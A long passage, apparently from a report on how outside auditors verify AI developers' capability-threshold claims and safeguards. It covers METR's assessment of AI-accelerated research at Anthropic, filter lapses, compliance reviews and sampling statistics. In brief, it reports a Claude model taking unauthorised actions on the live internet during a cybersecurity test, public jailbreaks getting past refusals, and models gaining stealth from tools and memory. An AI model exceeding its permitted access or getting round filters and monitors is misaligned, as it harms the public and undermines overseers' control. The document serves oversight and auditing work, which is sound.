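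The laboratory tasks are also only proxies. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, so a real attacker would have a harder job. But the attacker might also be much better at using models, and might have newer models and better tools. In the trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

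At this last step, people tend to draw conclusions broader than the test supports. An auditor can spot this by comparing the wording of the conclusion with what was tested. The trial supports the statement "novices with these models rarely completed the three tasks in eight weeks", but not "these models cannot help anyone make a weapon".

### Why inability is harder to show

An auditor can show that a model has an ability with one genuine success, even if her prompts were poor and her budget was small. She can show that it lacks the ability only if all seven steps were sound, because a mistake in any of them could explain the model's failure.

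Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculated how small doubts about each part of an argument reduce confidence in its conclusion. They divided a fragment of Goemans and colleagues' template, about detecting a new kind of attack and taking the model offline in time, into seven components. If the components are independent and the conclusion depends on all of them, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each. To be 95% confident overall, a reviewer must be 99.3% confident in every component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95.

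The test procedure also has seven steps. An auditor who was 95% confident in each step would be only about 70% confident in the conclusion if her doubts were independent. If she could not assume independence, she could add the seven 5% doubts together, which would guarantee only that her confidence should be at least 65%.

This arithmetic is too pessimistic for some arguments. If several different kinds of test support the same step, a fault in one need not invalidate the whole argument, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues acknowledge. An inability argument can also work well for a model far below the threshold, because even large errors in elicitation or scoring would not change the conclusion. Such an argument is hardest to make for a model near the threshold, where the answer matters most.

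It is also hard to see where a figure like 99.3% could come from. The same paper describes an experiment in which 50 copies of a small language model played different experts and estimated how likely various doubts were to be justified. They put the probability that evaluators under pressure would bias their choice of tasks at 66%. But copies of one model are hardly independent experts, and the paper acknowledges that confidence is difficult to quantify. It more usefully recommends that outsiders try to find faults in the argument, much as a prosecutor answers a defence lawyer.

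Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' review of Google DeepMind's argument suggests what such opponents find. They judged that the company's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. For instance, the reviewers could not tell whether the "model" in the argument included the tools and long-term memory it might have inside the company.

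*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on Google DeepMind's argument, rates this doubt as high. Tools, memory and accumulated context might give a model stealth that it lacked in the tests. According to the paper, there is a strong case for dropping the inability part and relying on controls over what the model can do. The safety claim would then depend on whether the safeguards work, as it does after a precautionary "cannot rule out" decision.

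### Checking the same result in three ways

Suppose the developer reports that its model failed all 50 attempts at the simulated network attack, and concludes that the model is below the threshold. An auditor could examine the reported results, rerun some of the attempts, or design her own tests.

| What the auditor does | What she could conclude | What she could miss | Who has done it |
|---|---|---|---|
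| Examines the developer's results and reasoning | The conclusion does or does not follow from the reported results | False or selective results, and abilities the tests did not draw out | Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, for Gemini 2.5 Pro; METR, for Anthropic's risk reports |
| Reruns a sample of the developer's tests | The reported results are probably accurate | Any ability that the developer's own prompts and tools failed to draw out | The Frontier Model Forum describes the practice without naming an example |
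| Designs and runs her own tests | The model has the ability, or a second, different effort also failed to find it | Abilities that both efforts failed to draw out | AISI, for Mythos Preview; METR, for GPT-5.6 Sol; Apollo Research, for a Claude model |

From the results alone, the reviewer could object that 50 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 5.8%. She could also check whether the developer had set a pass mark and justified its choice of task. This work is slow even when the reviewer doesn't test the model herself. The review of Google DeepMind's argument took six people about a day a week for three months, with very little help from the company.

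A verifier who reran ten of the attempts would have a good chance of catching a badly wrong report. She would see at least one success 89% of the time if the model's true success rate were 20%, but only 40% of the time if it were 5%. According to the Frontier Model Forum, reruns often reveal coding errors in the original tests or show that the model is surprisingly sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

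A third-party verifier would have to run its own tests to show that a model does better when testers put more effort into eliciting its capabilities. If the model failed those tests too, the result would strengthen the developer's conclusion that the model has not crossed the threshold, but only to the extent that the verifier's methods were different from the developer's and at least as good.

METR ran its own tests but still relied on the developer. OpenAI gave it the final version and a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the model's raw reasoning. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max earlier, it got a usable time horizon estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and based its judgement of low risk partly on that. It had no robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities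 to conclude that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

That judgement may well be right, but it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI, whose own determination was in question. OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve the post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

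## A worked case: Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

METR had much more information to work with at Anthropic, where it spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's research. The work was directly relevant to Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of the speed-up and a review of the claims about it in Anthropic's August risk report.

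### The threshold and Anthropic's determinations

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a rate of progress. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point at which Anthropic's AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic also has an early-warning threshold for the same ability, which its models should reach sooner.

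An auditor can test a model's hacking ability by giving it tasks and counting its successes, but she cannot test this threshold that way because it concerns a rate of progress. That rate depends on a company's staff, computers and data as well as its models, and it takes months to measure. To isolate AI's contribution, she also has to compare the company's actual progress with the progress it would have made without AI, which nobody can observe.

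The definition leaves her other choices too. "Progress" might mean higher test scores or more useful models, and one can improve without the other. The answer also depends on which earlier years she treats as normal, because two slow years of progress are easier to match than two fast ones.

Anthropic determined in August that it had not reached the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not believe AI had doubled its speed. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept rating the risk "low", but with less confidence than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic's report covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic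 Risk Report* adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not.

In September Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 5.5, describing how it had tested the model. The company now estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as Mowshowitz notes in his commentary on METR's findings, but it still found no sustained doubling attributable to AI.

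METR had doubts about this line of argument well before August. Its review of the February risk report concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its position on automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that research might speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. This matters for the threshold because a company could double its pace with AI assistants that never complete an important project alone.

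### What METR could see

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. METR was not paid for the work, which was separate from the employee-like access that six of its staff received in October.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, with samples of the tasks and marked answers. It also provided records of training compute, of how efficiently it trained its models, and of how much it spent running AI agents. METR could see how many people worked on what, and which staff the company credited with particular advances. It read internal surveys, counts of code by team, and documents about research that AI had done on its own, and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR and Anthropic had agreed beforehand on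 a wide scope for the interviews that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic refused to share relevant information at all.

METR's staff met often with two Anthropic researchers whom METR believed to be the company's best-informed people on this question. The researchers collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. An outsider could hardly have understood so much material in eleven weeks without such help. But METR also partly depended on the company it was assessing to decide which data were relevant, so an honest mistake by the researchers could have carried over into METR's conclusions.

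The length of the assessment mattered because METR changed its mind several times about what might hold back further progress as it received more detailed information. A team with only a week might have stopped at one of the views METR later abandoned.

### From test scores to a rate of progress

METR starts with test scores and ends with a claim about what is making Anthropic faster. Its argument relies mostly on measurement at first and mostly on judgement later.

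| Step | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Combine each model's test scores into an index | One capability score per model | Measurement, mostly on Anthropic's private tests |
| Compare growth before and after October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Calculation, after choosing a date and a set of models |
| Estimate the true change on well-specified tasks | About twice as fast, perhaps 1.3 or 3 times | Judgement |
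| Check whether faster growth in training compute explains it | Confident that it does not | Inference from unpublished data |
| Decide how much AI contributed | A majority, perhaps 80% | Judgement |
| Look for limits over the next 12 months | No significant ones found | Judgement, with little confidence |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes for models from many developers. It solves a practical problem. Tests become too easy and people replace them, so a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have few tests in common. The index puts models and tests on one scale with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. In its usual form, the expected score is:

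expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. If a is 0.2, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and a model ten points better should score 88%. Models 30 and 40 points better should score 99.8% and 99.97%, so a test that easy barely distinguishes them. The index therefore needs a supply of new, harder tests.

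According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version of the index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Outsiders therefore cannot inspect most of the benchmarks. Anthropic combines its data with Epoch's public data, but few benchmarks link the two sets, and the resulting scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

The next step is to fit one line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. The choice of date can change the result a great deal. Anthropic tried several dates when it analysed its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. With the break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of about 4.3.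 So little time followed the later break that one exceptional model largely determined the second slope.

Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, scored about one point above the old trend, compared with almost six points above it for Mythos Preview. This did not lower Anthropic's estimate, because the company drew its line through the best score to date and Opus 4.7 did not beat Mythos Preview. Such a line measures how fast the company's best model improves, so the scores of its weaker models don't affect it.

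By the autumn, METR had more data. It put the break at October 2025 and estimated that the scores had since grown 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models by the codenames METR received: Model 2, which finished training in July; Model 3, in August and September; and Model 4, in September and October.

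Those models greatly affect the conclusion. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise improved at its old pace. METR's estimate is also lower when it includes models from all developers. An outsider with only the published scores could therefore have examined them carefully and found little sign of the change.

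The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects the scatter in the scores but not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing, which is presumably why METR's own range, 1.3 to 3, is wider. The index's tests cover tasks that a computer can mark, and models may be improving more slowly at messy work with no clear right answer. The comparison also treats a point gained by a strong model as equal to a point gained by a weak one. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast.

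Other errors would push the estimate the other way. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (uncutnews.ch), a German translation of METR's summary, reports signs that some growth rates had recently risen again and evidence that the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

### From a faster rate to a cause

Even a perfectly measured doubling would not show that AI caused it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began growing about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to models that reason step by step and to reinforcement learning. A new way of training models seems to explain much of the 2024 change, which was about as large as the one METR measured at Anthropic. Something similar could have happened in late 2025.

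METR considered explanations other than AI for the acceleration. Developers have long improved their models by training them with more computing power, and Anthropic was using more, but METR was confident that the growth in training compute had not sped up enough to explain the acceleration. In Rodriguez's account of the reasoning, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR accepts that such causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Its best guess, with a great deal of uncertainty, is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

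This argument works by elimination, so its strength depends on whether the list of alternatives is complete. A series of smaller discoveries, each arriving as the gains from the last one faded, could also keep progress fast for a year. The attribution of particular advances to particular staff may have helped METR judge this possibility, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

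Staff estimates point the same way but are hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company proportionally.

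Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of them spent waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the rest of the work 12 times as fast, that work shrinks from five weeks to about three days, but the waiting remains. The project then takes 5.4 weeks, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast. A twelvefold gain reported by individuals is therefore compatible with roughly a doubling for the company, or with much less if they exaggerate.

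They probably do exaggerate. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median claimed speedup from AI was threefold, but the median claimed gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR suspects that even the lower figures may be too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts an earlier claim by Anthropic for a similar reason. Taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean that AI helped the company as much as if all its technical staff did everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

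Counts of code, by contrast, are exact but measure the wrong thing. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his calculation, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Progress also depends on more than researchers' output, including the computing power available for experiments.

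This evidence mainly makes AI a credible explanation for the acceleration in test scores, because people who use the models every day report large gains over the same period. None of it would establish a doubling by itself. The staff METR interviewed described AI mostly as an assistant that could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, though they reported "signs of life" that this might come soon.

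METR's researchers had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. This counts in favour of their conclusion, since they were less likely to have read the data expecting a doubling. They still disagreed among themselves about the result.

### Had the models crossed the threshold?

For its companion review of the August risk report, METR read the public version, a private version and other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are consistent because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arises. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

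Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in her own reading of her colleagues' assessment. She wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold itself. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied to METR's findings the day they appeared. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

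Part of the disagreement comes from the difference in dates. Anthropic's August determination used evidence up to 15 July, while METR estimated the pace in October, with the help of models that finished training in between. If progress was accelerating, the company could have been right in July and wrong by October. The September system card falls between the two, and its figure of "at least 1.5" does not rule out METR's estimate.

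The two sides may also be measuring different things. The August claim compared research with AI to the same research without it, whereas the 1.9 figure compares the company's progress with its own past. Making the 1.9 comparable to the August claim requires removing the part of the acceleration that AI did not cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9. METR's best guess is that AI caused 80% of that increase, or 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

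| Overall acceleration | AI's effect, if it caused 80% of the increase |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times |
| 2.25 times | 2 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times |

This arithmetic is rough because it assumes that the causes' effects can be added together and that AI contributed nothing before October 2025. AI was already helping by then, so the true gap between research with AI and without it could be wider. Still, on these numbers, someone could accept METR's central figures and deny that AI had doubled the pace of research. But someone who asks only whether two years of progress now take one would conclude from the 1.9 that Anthropic is at the threshold, within the margin of error.

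They may also disagree about whether a company should declare a crossing only when it believes one has happened, or whenever it cannot rule one out. METR's range runs from well below a doubling to well above it, so the first rule would let a company decline to declare and the second would require it to declare. Anthropic has followed the second, more cautious rule for biological weapons. On the published evidence, declaring a crossing was the better answer by October, because the data could not show that AI had doubled the pace of research but gave no good grounds for denying it, and the company's task-based tests no longer helped.

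McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress at Anthropic, including where the company stood against its policy, along with new steps on safety and security. According to Zinner, Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expects from future models. The company thereby accepted the threshold's consequences without establishing whether the models it already had in July or October met it. An auditor would still need to know when Anthropic's models first met the threshold to decide whether the safeguards were in place on time.

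### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. These terms were much weaker than the ones METR obtained in October, but METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, describe its access, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did.

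McCandlish defended the decision in his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he argued that an account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

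The argument is good for details a rival could copy, such as a more efficient training method, but less convincing for evidence that would reveal only the size of an effect. Readers cannot tell how much of the missing material is of each kind, or whether a given passage was removed for safety or business reasons. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. It isn't clear which way this would bias the company, since news of faster progress might both attract investors and worry regulators.

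Much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Infobae reports that METR therefore thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Another competent person might have read the same 100 pages and come to a different conclusion, so readers lose more by seeing only a summary than they would if the evidence were clear.

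According to uncutnews.ch, METR published a table of the main pieces of evidence, showing which it could discuss and which it could not. Readers can use the table to see which conclusions rest on withheld material. METR's estimate of 1.9 is also not far from Anthropic's own earlier figures of 1.7 and "at least 1.5". If Anthropic releases the newer models, outsiders can test them on public benchmarks. Scores close to the old trend would count against METR's estimate, though not decisively, because the public index uses different tests.

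No such check can verify the 80% figure, because that would require access to the unredacted report and the data behind it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for both.

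## Checking that the required safeguards exist and work

When a developer declares that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or that it cannot rule this out, an auditor has to check the required safeguards. This is easier in one respect than checking the threshold, because people built the safeguards and switched them on, so the auditor can inspect their settings and records.

Financial and security auditors check whether a control would meet the requirement if it worked as described (design), whether it is in place (presence), and whether it has worked throughout the period (operation). They check operation separately because a well-designed safeguard may be running on the day the auditor visits but have been off for most of the year. Many technology companies know this division from SOC 2, an American standard for security audits. A Type 1 report covers the controls and their design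 on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period of months.

### Evidence for filters, access and weights

Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections describes the kind of safeguards an auditor would check. The company's filters block a narrow class of harmful information and are designed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any harmful request. To protect the model weights from non-government attackers, the company uses two-person authorisation and limits how fast data can leave its network.

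The limit on outgoing data shows why the three questions need separate evidence. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and data can normally leave at 100 megabytes a second. A thief could copy them in under six hours, but a cap of one megabyte a second would stretch that to 23 days. The auditor checks the design by asking whether the security team would notice the theft within 23 days. She checks that the cap is in place by reading the setting. She can check that it stayed in place only by reading the history of changes. If an engineer lifted the cap for a weekend to move files, 17 terabytes could leave, and the setting would look correct again by Monday.

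| | Misuse filters | Restricted access | Protection of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The list of requests the filter should stop, compared with the threat in the policy; results of attacks on it | The rules for who may use the model or skip its filters, and who approves them | A list of likely thieves and their routes, with a control against each |
| Presence | A harmless test message that should set off the filter, sent on every route to the model | A comparison of live accounts with signed approvals | An attempt by one employee, acting alone, to open the weights |
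| Operation | The history of changes to settings; alert counts for each route | A sample of approvals from the whole period, including those of people who have left | Access logs; a record of every time someone suspended a control |

Software settings determine whether a filter runs, so a few tests on each route are enough if the auditor can also show that nobody changed the settings. A manager who approves access requests may be less careful on some days than others, so the auditor needs to check a sample of his decisions from the whole period.

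Developers also publish cases in which their filters caught real people. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes one of these cases, from May, in which the biological filters flagged a request for help with a grant application. The project would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. This is good evidence that the filter was running on that route that day. It doesn't show how many similar requests got through, because the company can report only what it noticed. All but one of the report's cases involved models outside the company's Fable and Mythos lines.

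### Lapses, and who found them

Anthropic first released a model with biological filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* explains that a setting meant for internal use switched off the blocking and the recording of alerts. About 50,000 contractors had nearly 133 million exchanges with the models in that time.

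In May 2025, Anthropic said its rules let some users work without the filters after it manually vetted their organisation's legitimacy, security practices and compliance with its policies. However, outside vendors screened the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have stopped even an unsophisticated malicious applicant.

An auditor who tested the filters as an ordinary customer would have found them working. If she had counted alerts from the contractors' platforms, she would have found none and might have concluded that the contractors were behaving well. She would have found the fault by sending a harmless test message from a contractor's account.

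Anthropic discovered the gap after publishing its February 2026 risk report. It then had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent on the affected platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The company's own teams had produced 757, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to test it. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

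Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk to the public. But it also concluded that undiscovered faults of this kind were more likely to exist than it had thought. In the same report, it raised its assessment of chemical and biological risk from very low to low but not negligible.

Clubic describes another lapse, this one involving restricted access, in April 2026. Contractors at a data-labelling firm exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Mythos Preview, which was not public. The flaw had been open for several weeks and had exposed the model for two of them. Anthropic learned of the flaw from an outside report and closed it within 90 minutes.

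Containment also failed during some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, when models that should have been in a closed simulation were connected to the open internet by mistake. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a fourth, from January, went unnoticed until August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three partly to a failure of operational security. These incidents are less clearly breaches of a capability-triggered safeguard, but they show that a wrong setting can go unnoticed for months.

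Anthropic itself found the filter gap and the January incident, as it had found its late evaluations in 2024. Insiders may be better placed to notice such lapses, but few outsiders have had the access to look for them. The list is mostly about Anthropic because it publishes its lapses. A developer with no known lapses may have better safeguards, or may have searched or disclosed less.

### What 59 clean records can show

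Suppose staff opened an unfiltered model 20,000 times last year, and a manager should have approved each session. An auditor draws 59 records at random and finds an approval for every one. The formula for failure-free tests of a shut-off function applies here too:

highest plausible exception rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/59) = 4.95%

She can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the sessions lacked an approval. With 58 records, the limit would be just over 5%. If one of the 59 is an exception, the limit rises to about 7.8%, and she would need a total of 93 records with no other exceptions to bring it below 5%.

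This is a reasonable way to check whether managers generally follow the procedure. But a 5% failure rate would still mean 1,000 unapproved sessions out of 20,000, and a thief may need only one. If there was exactly one, her sample has a 59 in 20,000 chance of including it, or about 0.3%. She would have to read 19,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The sample's exception rate is also the wrong measure of security against an attacker. It describes how often a procedure fails in ordinary use, where mistakes are scattered among many people, whereas a determined attacker looks for the exceptions. If one vendor in 100 has poor screening, he applies to that vendor and avoids the screening at the other 99. He may even have a genuine approval, in which case his session would count as compliant.

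The auditor is more likely to find problems if she picks some high-risk records, such as sessions by vendors' staff or by people about to leave the company, instead of choosing them all at random. She should also compare the log with a separate source, such as bills for computing time, to see whether any sessions are missing. Anthropic's alert log would have failed that comparison because it contained nothing from platforms with millions of exchanges.

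Anthropic's search for misuse has the same weakness. If staff read 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts and find nothing, about 35 of the 378 could still be concerning. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If the vendors' staff wrote those transcripts, such a person's messages would have been in the group that Anthropic sampled most lightly.

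### How a compliance review would work

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for checking whether a developer follows its own safety policy. It leaves whether the policy is good enough to a separate "adequacy review", so a company with a weak policy could pass a compliance review. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised compliance reviews when the paper appeared.

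The paper compares six kinds of reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) are good at reviewing compliance, managing risk and handling secrets, but know little about advanced AI. Evaluators such as METR know advanced AI well but are weaker in those areas. Consultancies, AI audit firms, security auditors and law firms have other shortcomings. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining reviewers, for example by having an accounting firm hire an evaluator. They rate consultancies' AI expertise low, which would apply to Accenture, though Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture relies mainly on the firm's AI business, Faculty.

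A reviewer can draw on four tiers of information:

- **Structural:** organisation charts, board minutes and public statements, which describe how the company intends to govern itself.
- **Procedural:** internal reports, system documentation and approval emails.
- **Operational:** staff interviews, meetings, and walkthroughs in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish.
- **Technical:** test results, system logs, monitoring tools and the reviewer's own tests of live systems.

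The reviewer can grade compliance against the policy's own wording, marking each sentence as a pass, a partial pass or a failure. This takes little effort but doesn't clarify vague sentences. Alternatively, the company can turn each promise into an objective with specific controls, and the reviewer can test a random sample of those controls. For a filter, the objective might be that nobody bypasses it without approval, and one control might be a weekly test message sent through every route. A third method grades each process on a five-level maturity scale, from improvised to continuously improving, usually with the third level as the target. Homewood and colleagues think this method probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

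They combine these choices into three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluator | Big Four firm and several specialists |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Grading | The policy as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
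| Published | That a review took place | The overall result; a summary goes privately to customers, industry bodies and government | A summary; fuller results go privately to the same groups |
| If the company fails | No delays | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

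The three packages differ in how likely they would have been to reveal the contractor gap. A minimalist reviewer, reading organisation charts and board minutes, would almost certainly have missed it, and the company could still have announced that a review had taken place. A more ambitious reviewer might have found it if an engineer had mentioned the setting. Only the comprehensive package includes system logs and live tests, and even that reviewer would have had to test the contractors' platforms to find the gap. Homewood and colleagues consider the first two packages feasible for a company's first review, but acknowledge that structural sources alone give limited assurance.

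### Costs and risks of a review

A review requires a fee for the reviewer and time from managers, engineers and lawyers. Some of this burden is the same for small and large companies, so small developers may be unable to afford a review. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one employee to deal with the reviewer and doing an internal review beforehand to fix the obvious problems. The internal review saves money, but unless the reviewer sees its findings, it may hide how the company behaves when no reviewer is due.

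Reviewers may also leak what they learn about security systems or unreleased models. The paper cites a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers all kinds of third parties, so it is weak evidence about reviewers. Logging which files each reviewer reads and dividing sensitive material among team members would reduce the risk.

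A reviewer who wrongly finds a company compliant gives its board and the public false confidence, and one who wrongly finds it noncompliant damages its reputation. Where the policy is too vague to apply, Homewood and colleagues would let the reviewer report that she could not determine compliance, which is more useful than passing the company anyway.

Employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, do not expect anything to change, or want a release that will raise the value of their shares. Lawyers may discourage frankness too, because a record that the company knew about a danger and did nothing could count against it in court. Besides private interviews, the paper suggests anonymous surveys and bonuses for compliance, but the bonuses could give staff another reason to hide failures.

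The main argument for reviews is that they make companies more likely to follow their policies, which is based on research into other industries. People tend to perform better when they expect an audit. It is less certain whether the improvement lasts after the auditor leaves, and the paper warns that employees may change their habits only around review time.

### Outside tests of safeguards

In 2024, before Anthropic introduced its biological filters, AISI tested how well a Claude model refused malicious requests. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reports that the testers got past the safeguards in most cases using jailbreaks that were already public. This was strong evidence against those safeguards, because an attacker would have needed no special skill, but it does not apply to the later filters.

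An auditor must also record which safeguards were on during a test. On 4 August 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI cybersecurity test. AISI had given the model internet access, and the model was deliberately running without its cyber safeguards, so the incident is evidence about the model's behaviour and the tester's precautions, but not about the filters applied when customers use the model.

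SecureBio has assessed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It tests a version as close as possible to the one customers will use, and also asks for one without filters or safety training. If the unfiltered model completed 60% of a set of biological tasks and the filtered one 3%, the safeguards would account for the difference on those tasks. SecureBio also keeps some tasks private. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the private ones, the shared ones may have leaked into its training data.

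SecureBio did a different kind of check in its pilot review of the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It worked from the non-public data behind the company's risk determination and from answers to its follow-up questions, according to a LessWrong post, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. The contents of the February report list the company's mitigations and evidence on the availability of highly effective universal jailbreaks and how the company fixed them. With that material, a reviewer can judge whether the safeguards' design suits the threat and whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

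A review of this kind is much weaker at checking whether safeguards are working. In February, the filters were off for 50,000 contractors, and Anthropic did not know. The company could have given the reviewer everything it had used to write the report, and answered every question honestly, without revealing the gap. To find it, the reviewer would have needed to inspect the live settings or send test messages.

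Other reviews have drawn on less evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. The LessWrong post criticizes Anthropic for disclosing no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk for Mythos 5.1, although outsiders had reviewed a near-final version for other risks.

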